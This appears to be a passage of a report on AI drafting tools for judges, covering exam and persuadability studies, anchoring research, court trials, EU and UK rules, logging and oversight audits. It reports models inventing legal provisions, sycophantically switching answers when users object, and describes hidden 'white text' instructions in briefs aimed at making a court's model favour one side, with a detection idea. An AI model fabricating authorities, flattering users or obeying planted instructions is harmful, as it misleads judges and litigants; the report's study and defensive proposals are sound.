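| GPT-4o: use of legal provisions (of 30) | 28 | 28 | 28 |

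All three drafts failed, and each contained errors that would have disqualified a human candidate. GPT-4.1's judgment came closest to a real one. One comment was that it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the committee also thought at first that the drafts were sound. On closer reading, members found that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that wasn't in the case and relied on earlier rulings that had little to do with it.

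Claude's judgment got the outcome largely right, but its reasoning was contradictory and it cited provisions that don't exist. A court could easily overlook these errors, and a test that only compared which party won would have counted the judgment as a success.

GPT-4o's marks are a reason to be cautious about automatic review. Even when given the correct analysis, it gave 28 out of 30 for legal provisions to three judgments that the committee had given zero. It also scored the worst judgment within five points of the best. A tool like Deep Verify has a narrower task, checking one sentence at a time against a source, and may well do it better. But when a company advertises several verification passes, a court should ask whether each pass looks something up or only uses another model to assess the text.

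The same models did much better at formal checks. GPT-4.1 extracted details such as the filing date, the fee paid and the length of the deadline from 101 case descriptions with about 98% accuracy. But only 4% of the appeals in that dataset were late, so the dataset is a poor test of whether the model would catch a late one. Karp and colleagues expect large productivity gains from having models do these checks and a person review the results.

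The exam involved a single case, and the committee presumably knew that the candidates were machines, since the models took it after the official exam had ended. All three models are now several generations old, and a current one might pass. It would then produce fewer bad drafts, but those drafts would be no easier to recognise. The models already wrote well enough in 2025 to hide weak reasoning, so a judge can't tell from a draft's polish whether it needs a closer look.

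### The better brief or the better case

Judges are supposed to listen to both sides without simply siding with the more skilful lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how language models handle this, using 15 appeals in which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side.

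Twenty model set-ups, using the same models or others, then acted as judges. The models ranged from large commercial ones to small open ones, all from 2025. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from two different advocates, and had to name the winner. The judges made about 24,000 decisions in total.

Every advocate appeared at random on both sides of the cases, so the strength of the cases should even out. If a judge model ignored the quality of the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure how far the results depart from half:

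**Persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n**

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the numbers of wins for two advocates who meet *n* times. If one wins 75 of 100 meetings and the other 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

All 20 set-ups could be persuaded to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge model. In the most lopsided pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and 91% of the time. That range was 66% to 79% for the large judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the companies whose models Learned Hand uses.

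In 100 evenly balanced disputes where the landlord always had the stronger brief, a tool that behaved like those large models would draft between 66 and 79 rulings for the landlord instead of about 50. AI wrote both briefs in the study, so the gap could arise between a landlord who pays for the latest chatbot and a tenant who uses an old one, even if neither has a lawyer.

The study can't show whether the better case lost, because Suttle and Lillis chose hard appeals with no agreed right answer. They also didn't test human judges, who may be just as easily persuaded by a good advocate. And being persuaded is sometimes right, because a stronger brief may contain a legal point that the weaker one lacks.

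An advocate model that saw a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same model without the summary in all eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins. Legal substance therefore seems to matter somewhat. But two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments did not rank GPT-4o as low as the models did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, little better than chance, so their choices are an unreliable standard.

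A low persuadability score isn't necessarily good, either. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average score when set to do minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, its chosen winner changed in 58% of trials, about as often as if it had picked by coin toss. The model apparently couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one, and its low score didn't reflect a stable view of the case.

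In another test, each model first decided the case without any arguments and then read a single argument for the other side. The large commercial models changed their answer in only 7% to 19% of trials, while one open model did so in 93%. The results changed when the models also saw their own first answer, as they would in a chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large allowance for reasoning, then switched in 55% of trials instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A judge who tests a draft by typing an objection may therefore get a new draft that agrees with her, but the change isn't evidence that she was right.

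Swapping the order of the sides also changed the large models' choice of winner in 11% to 18% of trials, though some of this is ordinary variation between runs. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in up to about 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which may explain all of its 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree in at most about 6% of cases, but swapping the sides changed its winner in 18%.

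A court could build this test into the drafting tool. The tool would draft each tentative ruling twice, once with the moving party's brief first and once with the other side's first. If the two drafts named different winners, the tool would hide both and show the judge the briefs and the points where the drafts differed.

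## Whether the judge or the tool answers first

A drafting tool that hides its drafts when they conflict leaves the judge to form her own view in those cases. A court could go further and hide every draft until the judge has formed her own view. Suppose the homeowner with the leaking pipe wins, and the judge has to decide how much the insurer owes. If the tool answers first, the judge sees a draft that awards $40,000, which may move her own estimate towards that figure. Tools like the one in the Los Angeles pilot make it easy for the tool to answer first, because the draft can be ready before the hearing.

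If the judge answers first, she decides the amount and the tool then writes the reasons. The tool can't influence her decision, but it also gives her no reason to doubt the amount.

### Sentences that followed a throw of the dice

Psychologists have tested anchoring on legal professionals by describing a crime to them and telling them what sentence someone has demanded. In one experiment, a computer science student played the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that, for the same crime, judges who considered his demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. That difference is more than a third of the 22-month gap between the demands.

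A judge could reasonably give weight to a real prosecutor's demand, because it might contain information about the case. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) therefore used demands that contained none. The effect sizes in the table come from *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), a later review that pooled such experiments. An effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within a group.

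| Where the demand came from | Legal professionals | *d*, high demand against low |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant source | 42 | 0.83 |
| A random choice, as the participants knew | 39 | 0.71 |
| Dice that the participants threw themselves | 52 | 0.80 |

These experiments were small. In the first one, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1.5.

Bystranowski and colleagues got a firmer estimate by pooling 29 studies with 8,549 participants, 2,177 of them legal professionals or law students. Seeing a number rather than none had an effect size of 0.58, and seeing a high number rather than a low one had an effect size of 0.91. Journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, and correcting for this reduced the two figures to 0.40 and 0.62. The correction is uncertain because the experiments differed so much.

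If judges' awards in the homeowner's case had a standard deviation of $10,000, an effect of 0.40 would mean that a figure on the screen moves the average award by about $4,000. The 0.40 effect is the better estimate for a court deciding whether to show a figure at all, while the larger effect matters more to a party choosing between a modest claim and an ambitious one.

Legal training seems to help only a little, if at all. The effect of seeing a number was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for lay people, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nor was the difference between the two groups in the effect of seeing a high rather than a low number. In studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie also found that judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years (*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric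 Judgments?*). A sentencing form can therefore influence a judge even if it recommends no sentence.

Nielsen and colleagues cite another laboratory experiment, by Spamann and colleagues in 2021, in which judges and students decided sentences. An arbitrary anchor affected their decisions at least as much as precedent did. The 2021 paper's subtitle begins "No Precedent Effects", so this comparison doesn't show that the anchor had a large effect.

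### Why an accept button may make anchoring worse

Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works, and the answer affects which remedy a court should choose. One theory is that people briefly consider whether the anchor is right, which brings supporting evidence to mind. A judge who sees $40,000 would think first of the ruined floor and the hotel bills. If so, making her look for evidence on the other side should help. Another theory is that the anchor doesn't change what she believes about the damage, only which dollar figure she attaches to it. In that case, more evidence wouldn't help much, but a list of awards in similar cases might. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the research doesn't favour either theory.

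The first theory also predicts stronger anchoring when people must first compare their answer with the anchor. In the experiments with high and low numbers, the effect was 1.06 when participants had to make this comparison and 0.78 when they only saw the number. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared in the experiments that compared showing a number with showing none. It is still a reason to be careful with "accept" and "reject" buttons, which require this comparison, unlike an empty box for the judge's own figure.

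The meta-analysis includes only experiments found in a search that ended in 2019, so they predate today's language models. The experiments also used hypothetical cases and measured only amounts of money and lengths of time. Their findings apply most directly to a draft that proposes damages or a criminal sentence. A recommendation without a number may influence judges less, and in the Dane County risk-score trial the printout changed a modest share of decisions.

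### A Shenzhen court where the judge decides first

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) studies a court in Shenzhen, China, arguably the first in the world to use a language model systematically to write judicial opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Liu and Li consider this order typical and expect it to last.

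As with Frauke, this order protects the outcome from the tool's influence but weakens the check on it. Under the Shenzhen method, a judge who had decided that the homeowner reported the leak too late would ask the model for reasons why late notice defeats the claim. Nothing in that request would prompt the model to mention the plumber's letter. If the model also misquoted the policy in the insurer's favour, the error would fit the judge's existing view. Nielsen and colleagues quote Liu and Li's warning that judges "can easily overlook errors that align with their decisions". This explains how such errors get through but doesn't show how often they do.

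One British judge regarded writing as part of deciding, and Nielsen and colleagues similarly ask whether a judge who doesn't draft her own opinion is deciding the case at all. In Shenzhen, the tool supplies a justification for the judge to read, so she doesn't have to find one herself.

The judge's first decision may not be entirely independent either. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the Shenzhen system analyses the facts and key issues, finds precedents and can analyse statements in real time during a trial. A judge who uses these functions sees the tool's account of the dispute before she decides it.

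The Academy reports that the court's civil and commercial judges each resolved an average of 49 cases a month in the three months after the launch, up 48.5% from 33 the previous year. The total number of cases resolved rose by only 31%. If both comparisons cover the same months, about 12% fewer judges were sharing the work, which the tool wouldn't explain. Zheng (2026) reports the court's later claim that each judge handled 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. Neither figure comes with a comparison group of judges who lacked the tool or measures whether the decisions were right.

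### A randomised trial with 1,559 sitting judges

An experiment in Pakistan has provided that comparison group. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe it in *Courts of Tomorrow* as the first large-scale field experiment of its kind. They worked with the country's judiciary to give trial judges a chatbot called JudgeGPT, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. For each question, it retrieves ten passages and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

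About half of Pakistan's trial judges volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The last two columns compare each group's use of JudgeGPT with that of the judges who had no access.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
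| The general course only | 182 | – | – |

The training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments. It taught judges to use the tool for tasks such as improving a text or summarising a document, and to check its sources. It also warned them about open questions not tied to a particular law or precedent, because the model is more likely to invent answers to those.

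The trial varied who had the tool and who had training, so it can't show whether it is better for the judge or the tool to answer first. The chat logs give some idea of which order judges choose. Nearly 60% of the prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already decided and wanted the model to write, edit or format the text, as in Shenzhen. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to assess the right decision, or to produce reasoning or an order without much guidance, so the two orders were about equally common. The training seems to have shifted judges towards deciding first, but this classification of prompts is rough because a judge can decide without telling the chatbot.

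Court records don't break down resolved cases by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts. In the median district, about 20% of judges had received JudgeGPT with training in the spring of 2024. That share was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year than a share of zero, an increase of 6.3%.

That is a large increase for one judge in five to produce. If those judges had ordinary caseloads and accounted for the whole increase, each must have resolved about 32% more cases. Yet they each typed a little over 200 prompts in 40 weeks, or roughly one for every five cases, given that the average judge in the trial decides 115 cases a month. Such a large effect from so little use would be surprising, and the true effect may well be smaller. The researchers' estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts about $38 depends on the same result.

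Comparing districts also has a weakness. According to a design document in the trial's registry, also called *Courts of Tomorrow*, the researchers first randomised 980 volunteers, giving 488 the tool in early 2024 and making the other 492 wait. The randomisation did not determine how many judges in each district volunteered, and districts with many keen volunteers might have been speeding up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with many and few trained judges looked similar beforehand, which makes this less likely. However, they have only one year of court records from after the launch, and they added those records to the study after registering it.

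Faster work doesn't seem to have led to more appeals. The appeal rate fell by less than 1%, and the change was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. Appeal courts may take years to decide how many of the judgments were wrong.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the courses, and used a GPT model to compare each judge's earlier and later ones. The model rated the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and training, and in 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. This gives the ratings some support, but the opinions from judges with the tool also contained more AI-generated text, and a GPT model may give higher ratings to writing that resembles its own. A well-written justification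 for a wrong decision could also score highly.

### Recording a provisional view

The most direct way to keep the tool from answering first is to lock its draft until the judge has entered a view. In the homeowner's case, she would enter who should win, how much the award should be and her main reason. If she enters $28,000 and then sees $40,000 in the draft, she may still raise her figure, but she will know that she changed it and can ask herself what in the draft persuaded her.

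Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing* because they make users think before they can see or accept the machine's answer. The best-known early test is *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, in which lay people made decisions about food. *To Trust or to Think* compared ordinary AI advice with three cognitive forcing designs. One asked for the person's own answer first, one delayed the advice, and one showed it only on request. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI displayed its answer and an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

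That dislike matters more in a court than in an experiment, because a judge who finds the locked screen irritating can type "claimant, $1" to open it, or ask a chatbot on her phone. The court would then have a record of a provisional view she never held.

Later research is unclear on whether making people think helps. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Changes intended to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. The changes varied widely, so these counts don't show whether cognitive forcing works. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a sequential procedure, in which people normally answer, see the advice and answer again. An experiment in which everyone answers first can't show whether answering first is better.

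A provisional view can also become an anchor. After typing $28,000, the judge may defend that figure against a draft that correctly includes the hotel bills. The form could reduce this risk by having her enter a range and the fact most likely to change her mind. It should also make clear that nobody will treat a change as an admission of error.

### Delaying or hiding the recommendation

A delay is less work for the judge than a form. The tool could withhold its draft for ten minutes, or until she has opened both briefs. But she could spend the ten minutes answering email, or open the briefs without reading them.

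A better version would delay only the proposed result. The judge would get the timeline and the relevant passages at the start, which would save her some reading time, and she would see the proposed result after entering her own view. The recommendation couldn't influence that view, but a poor selection of evidence still could, for example if the tool left the plumber's letter out of the timeline.

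The tool could also hide its recommendation unless the judge asks for it. This suits judges who want help only with difficult cases, though the model may be least reliable in those cases.

### Asking for the strongest contrary argument

In the Shenzhen order, the judge could ask the model to argue against her decision before arguing for it. If she has decided that the homeowner reported the leak too late, the tool would look for the best case that the report was made in time. It should find the exception in the policy and the plumber's letter. A judge writing in *Judicature* describes testing AI tools in chambers for several jobs, including reviewing the chambers' own work, where the human draft also comes first.

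A language model can write a fluent argument against almost any decision, including a correct one, so the judge can't infer that she is wrong just because the model has produced one. A counterargument is useful if it includes a fact or an authority she hadn't considered. The screen should show those first and link each one to its source. If the model only rephrases a point she has already rejected, she can move on quickly.

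The request also has to be neutral. If the judge types "I think the notice was late, but am I wrong?", a model that tends to agree with its user may produce a weak objection. The tool could avoid this by sending the model the file and the losing side's position without saying that the judge has rejected it.

### Showing a draft for each side

Another option is to give the judge two drafts from the start, one awarding the homeowner $40,000 and one awarding her $10,000. The evidence on whether a second number weakens the influence of the first is mixed. Bystranowski and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 when the anchor appeared alone and 0.40 when a competing number appeared too, in experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor. The effect was if anything larger with a competing number in experiments that compared high anchors with low ones, though few of those experiments included a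 competing number.

Seeing two numbers may also lead the judge to choose one near the middle, even when that is wrong. If the policy covers every item on the homeowner's list, the correct award is $40,000, not $25,000. Paired drafts make more sense for a question of law, such as when the 30 days began, because the judge can compare the reasons and has no midpoint to choose. They take twice as long to read, though, and she would still need to know whether one draft looks better only because the model had a better brief to work from.

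### What the extra time buys

A judge who answers before seeing the tool's answer can lose all the time the tool would save. In the trial by Worledge and colleagues, law students reviewed the average requirement 25.9% faster with the Default Assistant. A reviewer who checked the whole file alone and then compared her answers with the tool's would lose that saving and spend extra time on the comparison. Entering a quick guess before reading the file would be faster, but it wouldn't do much to protect her from being swayed by the tool's answer.

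Whether the extra time improves accuracy depends largely on how good the tool is. In an invented example, a judge who sees the tool's yes-or-no recommendations straight away accepts 50% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the right ones. If she answers first, she accepts only 30% of the wrong ones but rejects 4% of the right ones, because she sticks to her own view a little too often.

| Per 1,000 cases | Tool right in 93% | Tool right in 70% |
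|---|---|---|
| Mistakes avoided by rejecting more wrong advice | 14 | 60 |
| Mistakes added by rejecting more right advice | 19 | 14 |
| Net change | 5 more mistakes | 46 fewer mistakes |

With these rates, having the judge answer first improves accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. A court with a very accurate tool might spend the extra time and get slightly worse results. With the weaker tool, ten extra minutes per case would come to 167 hours per 1,000 cases, or about 3.6 hours for each mistake avoided. That is worth the time if the mistake would send someone to prison or take a child from a parent, but probably not for a £500 dispute over a used car.

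If the parties are entitled to a judge's own decision, the court has a reason besides accuracy to make her answer first, and it applies even when the tool would have been right. This argument is strongest for credibility, sentencing and other questions on which reasonable judges differ, and weakest for questions like whether a form contains a signature.

A quicker compromise is to hide the recommendation in a random tenth of routine cases until the judge has answered. Ten extra minutes in each of those cases would average one minute per routine case. The court would learn how often judges disagree with the tool and how often they then switch, which it can't learn from a log of accepted recommendations. Judges would also get some practice deciding without help. For serious cases, the court could require judges to give a provisional view before seeing the recommendation every time.

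### Clerks' memos anchor judges too

Judges were reading memos and draft rulings from human clerks long before language models, and a clerk's draft also gives the judge an answer before she has formed her own. Participants followed numbers from a computer science student and from dice, so there is little reason to expect a trusted clerk's $40,000 to anchor a judge less than a tool's. A court that worries about judges reading AI drafts first should also ask whether they ought to form a provisional view before reading clerks' memos.

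The comparison with a clerk fails when the judge wants to know how the tool reached its answer. She can ask a clerk why the memo proposes $40,000, and he may admit that he was unsure about the hotel bills or skipped an exhibit. A model can also generate an explanation, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the figure. A clerk can also keep arguing if he thinks the judge is wrong, whereas some models readily change their answer when a user objects.

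A shared tool also repeats its mistakes across the whole court, whereas one clerk's mistakes affect only one judge. If the tool undervalues water damage, comparing judges' awards won't expose the error, because all the awards will be too low.

Clerks have limited time, so some judges decide many cases without a memo. A drafting tool can give these judges a proposed answer in every case, including those they used to decide from the parties' papers alone. If a clerk does write a memo but reads the tool's draft first, the judge may take their agreement as confirmation, even though the draft may have influenced the clerk. To give the judge an independent second opinion, the clerk would have to write his conclusion before opening the draft.

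## Rules on oversight, records and disclosure

The EU's AI Act and the guidance for judges in England and Wales both require a person to stay in charge, but they leave it largely to courts and vendors to work out what that means for a tool's interface. Neither requires a judge to form her own view before she opens a tool's draft.

### Which court tools the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 8(a) of its Annex III covers tools meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, says this class doesn't extend to purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff. It adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

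Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise fall under point 8(a). An exempt tool might carry out a narrow procedural task, prepare for a person's assessment, or improve work a person has already finished. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a European Commission web page, applies these rules to typical court tools.

| What the tool does | Status | What could change it |
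|---|---|---|
| Drafts a ruling or its reasons | High-risk | – |
| Drafts small-claims decisions from case data and templates | High-risk | – |
| Finds relevant precedents by analysing the facts | High-risk | Searching only by keyword or area of law |
| Extracts facts and groups similar cases | Could be exempt | Adding suggested text based on earlier outcomes |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it doesn't address | Exempt | Suggesting how to resolve them |
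| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Not covered | Evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not covered | Selecting or summarising the key arguments |

On this reading, OLGA's sorting of diesel appeals could be exempt. The extension that picks out a matching model decision would probably make the whole tool high-risk, because the Service Desk assesses linked functions together. Frauke would probably have been high-risk too, even though the judge chose the outcome first.

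The treatment of timelines is harder to defend because the duties depend mainly on a tool's intended purpose. Even if the vendor never meant the tool to evaluate anything, its timeline of the homeowner's insurance claim could omit the plumber's letter or present one side's date as fact. The duties can therefore fail to cover a tool that leaves out the fact that decides a case.

The vendor is the first to assess whether its own tool qualifies for an exemption. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have sections on this self-assessment, registering and monitoring exempt systems, and preventing circumvention. A court buying a "preparatory" tool should ask for the vendor's written assessment and check whether it covers every function the judges will see.

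### Duties that begin in 2027, or in 2030

The high-risk duties for court tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Legislators moved it partly because the technical standards that vendors need to comply were delayed.

The duties apply to tools already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, but high-risk tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that starts using a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030. The duties could apply sooner if the vendor replaces the language model inside the tool, as vendors often do, and regulators count that as a significant design change.

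The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding. A court could arguably meet this duty with a short online course.

### What the Act requires of the tool and the court

Article 14 requires the vendor to design a high-risk tool so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. That person must also be able to decide not to use the tool in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The design must also enable the person to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

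Making judges aware of the risk of relying too heavily on a tool is a weak safeguard. A warning above every draft might satisfy a lenient regulator, but judges would soon stop reading it. It also wouldn't deter a judge who follows a recommendation because doing so protects her from blame, as Albright suggested happened in Kentucky.

Article 26 also requires the court to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A judge has the authority to reject a draft, but a research attorney who checks default judgments may need explicit permission to depart from the tool's output, and enough time to do so.

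The Act also requires high-risk tools to record events automatically. The court must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a court that wants to trace an error after an appeal.

### England and Wales: read the documents yourself

Judges in England and Wales follow the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which also covers clerks and judicial assistants. Judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. They should discuss AI use with their staff and must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it. Nobody may enter confidential information into a public chatbot.

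The guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task. It advises against using AI for legal analysis or to find new legal information that the judge can't verify independently. It also says judges "must always read the underlying documents", but doesn't specify whether that means every document in the file or only those the summary cites. If judges must read every document, a summary can help a judge find her way around the file but can't save her much reading. If she need only read the cited documents, she may never open an important one that the summary leaves out.

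In October 2026 the judiciary added a position statement from Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning. All oversight of the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools will go through a central steering group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) describes the statement as applying alongside the 2025 guidance, so the duty to read the documents remains.

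Birss's own habit fits these rules. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* reports that he uploads each judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot after he has finished writing it, and asks it to find any inconsistencies. The chatbot isn't always right, but he has already written his reasons and can recognise a bad suggestion.

### California: a policy for each court

California leaves more to individual courts. CalMatters reports that the state's Judicial Council required courts to create a policy before using generative AI, and that most superior courts now have one. Ho and Martin (2026) point out in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that a court may also ban generative AI from chambers.

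The mandatory rule covers court staff in all their work, but it covers judges only in tasks outside their role of deciding cases. The separate standard for judges deciding cases is only a recommendation. A research attorney who drafts a tentative ruling with AI must therefore follow the court's policy, while a judge who drafts the same ruling with AI may be subject only to the recommendation.

A local policy can fit a court's tools better than national guidance can, but litigants with similar cases in neighbouring counties may get different protection. American federal courts vary even more, because individual judges often set the rules. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, about 20% of federal judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, 18% discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 but has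 not made it public.

### From a duty to a screen

A right to override the tool does little good if overriding is tiresome. "Reject" should be as visible as "accept" and take about as much work. A judge who rejects a draft ruling shortly before a hearing shouldn't have to start from a blank page. The tool could remove the proposed result and reasons but keep the linked passages and the undisputed background.

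Many designs would ask a judge to explain each override of the tool's suggestion. If she can accept a suggestion with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the form makes agreeing easier. A fairer form would ask for a one-sentence explanation in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections.

To help judges meet their duty to verify, the tool should attach a source link to every factual or legal claim and mark any claim that has none. The English guidance also warns of "white text", which a computer can read but a person can't see. A litigant could use it to hide an instruction in a brief telling the model to favour his side. Source links wouldn't reveal this, because the judge would open the linked page and see an ordinary brief. The software could compare the text stored in the file with the words visible in an image of each page, and show the judge any difference before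 the model processes the file.

A judge also needs time in her schedule to review drafts, and a rule that she must verify everything doesn't provide it. Suppose she receives 40 drafts a week and needs 25 minutes to check each one properly, which takes nearly 17 hours. If the court responds to the faster drafting by giving her 60 cases, checking takes 25 hours. If she still has only 17, she can spend just 17 minutes on each draft.

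The court would do better to use a pilot to measure how long careful checking takes, and set caseloads accordingly, than to lock the accept button for 25 minutes. A lock wouldn't guarantee that the judge reads the draft. A very quick approval can still be a warning sign. A 3,000-word draft takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an approval after 40 seconds suggests that she didn't read it, unless she had read it elsewhere.

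### What the log should contain

A useful log would record:

- the question and the files that the judge or clerk gave the tool
- the model, its version and its settings
- the searches it ran and the pages it retrieved
- the output exactly as the screen displayed it
- the sources that the judge opened, her edits and her decision

A record of an AI tool's searches can reveal gaps that aren't apparent from its memo. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5, a recent model from Anthropic, to check whether a federal agency had properly answered objections to its repeal of environmental rules. The public had sent in 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the model downloaded more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memo with precise citations. Only the record of its steps showed that it had retrieved just the top ten results for each search. A judge who read only the memo could have taken it for a complete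 survey and missed an objection raised by a single group.

Ho and Martin also want courts to record the model and version, because a later update may make a result impossible to reproduce. Newsom did not specify the model or version of ChatGPT in his *Snell* opinion.

### Who may read the log

A log this detailed also exposes the judge's thinking. If she types "I think the notice was late, but am I wrong?", the insurer's lawyers would want to see it before the hearing. Courts generally keep a judge's notes and her discussions with clerks confidential so that she can try out an idea and drop it.

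One solution is to keep two logs. A technical log would record times, model versions, retrieved pages and whether the judge accepted the output. A second log would hold her prompts, the drafts and her edits. Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of events relevant to risks and monitoring. It seems possible to meet this requirement without keeping every word a judge types.

The judge could read both logs for her own cases. Court-appointed reviewers could read the technical log and, once all appeals have ended, prompts and edits from a random sample of cases, with names removed. Court managers would get only totals, because judges would have a new reason to agree with the tool if managers could see how often each judge overrides it. Parties would normally see neither log, although a court might need an exception when someone credibly alleges that a ruling contains invented material.

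The vendor should see as little as possible of what judges enter into the tool. Ho and Martin warn that an AI company that is a party to a case could read the judge's prompts and revise its litigation strategy. They recommend contracts that bar the vendor from retaining data or training on it and that restrict its staff's access to prompts. The court can still keep logs under these terms if it stores them on a system it controls.

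In the EU, the Omnibus lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documentation kept under the Act, which might include logs. They make these requests through the authority that supervises AI products. Under the Act, this supervision must not affect judges' independence, but it is not yet clear what regulators will treat as interference. A court that keeps a separate technical log could at least hand that over without revealing how a judge reached her decision.

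### The objection that the judge only signs

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they have two flaws. People mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the tool, who gets the blame if it is wrong.

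Legal scholars have applied a similar argument to judges. A court would demand very strong evidence before letting a tool decide cases alone, but may accept much weaker evidence for a tool that only assists. If the judge then follows nearly all of the tool's recommendations, the tool is deciding cases without the evidence the court would have demanded. People also tend to pay less attention when a machine is usually right, and a judge who only supervises may lose some of the skill she needs to notice mistakes.

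One proposed remedy is to have the tool do whole tasks that don't need a judge, such as transcription, and have the judge do the rest without it. Where the two contributions can't be separated, courts might have to ban the tool. This would stop tools from drafting most rulings, but it wouldn't solve the problem completely. Even a task that seems separate, such as organising evidence, can affect the ruling if the tool leaves a decisive letter out of the timeline.

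In these studies, people often rejected a tool's advice instead of simply signing off on it. Decision-makers in Dane County rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, and the law students with the Default Assistant caught most of its mistakes. But the students also rejected so much good advice that they were barely more accurate than the tool alone. This supports Green's doubts about oversight, though here the problem was rejecting too much advice rather than too little. There is no comparable evidence from sitting judges on draft rulings, which take the most work to reject.

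Green proposes moving the burden to the institution, which would have to justify adopting a tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit this to public review before adopting it. The AI Act requires less. Article 27 makes public bodies describe their oversight measures before they first use most high-risk tools, but a description can be accurate even if the measures fail.

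### Planting errors and auditing overrides

A court could produce the evidence that Green asks for by planting errors in drafts, as suggested earlier for old motions. In live cases, the software would save the correct draft, replace one real citation with an invented one, and reveal the change when the judge tries to sign. It would then restore the original. The software should not plant omissions in live cases, because a judge who reads a draft without the plumber's letter might form a view that she doesn't fully revise later.

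Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones get through. If judges catch a share *c* of the planted errors and also find *k* real errors:

**Estimated real errors missed = k/c − k**

If judges catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and find 12 real ones, the estimated total of real errors is 12/0.8 = 15, so they missed about three. This assumes real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which they often won't be. If judges catch only 40% of real errors, the total is 30 and they missed 18. The court should therefore base its planted errors on mistakes the tool has actually made, including subtle ones.

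Judges who know about the test may read more carefully. This makes the results of an occasional test look better than they should, but the extra care is a benefit if the test continues for years.

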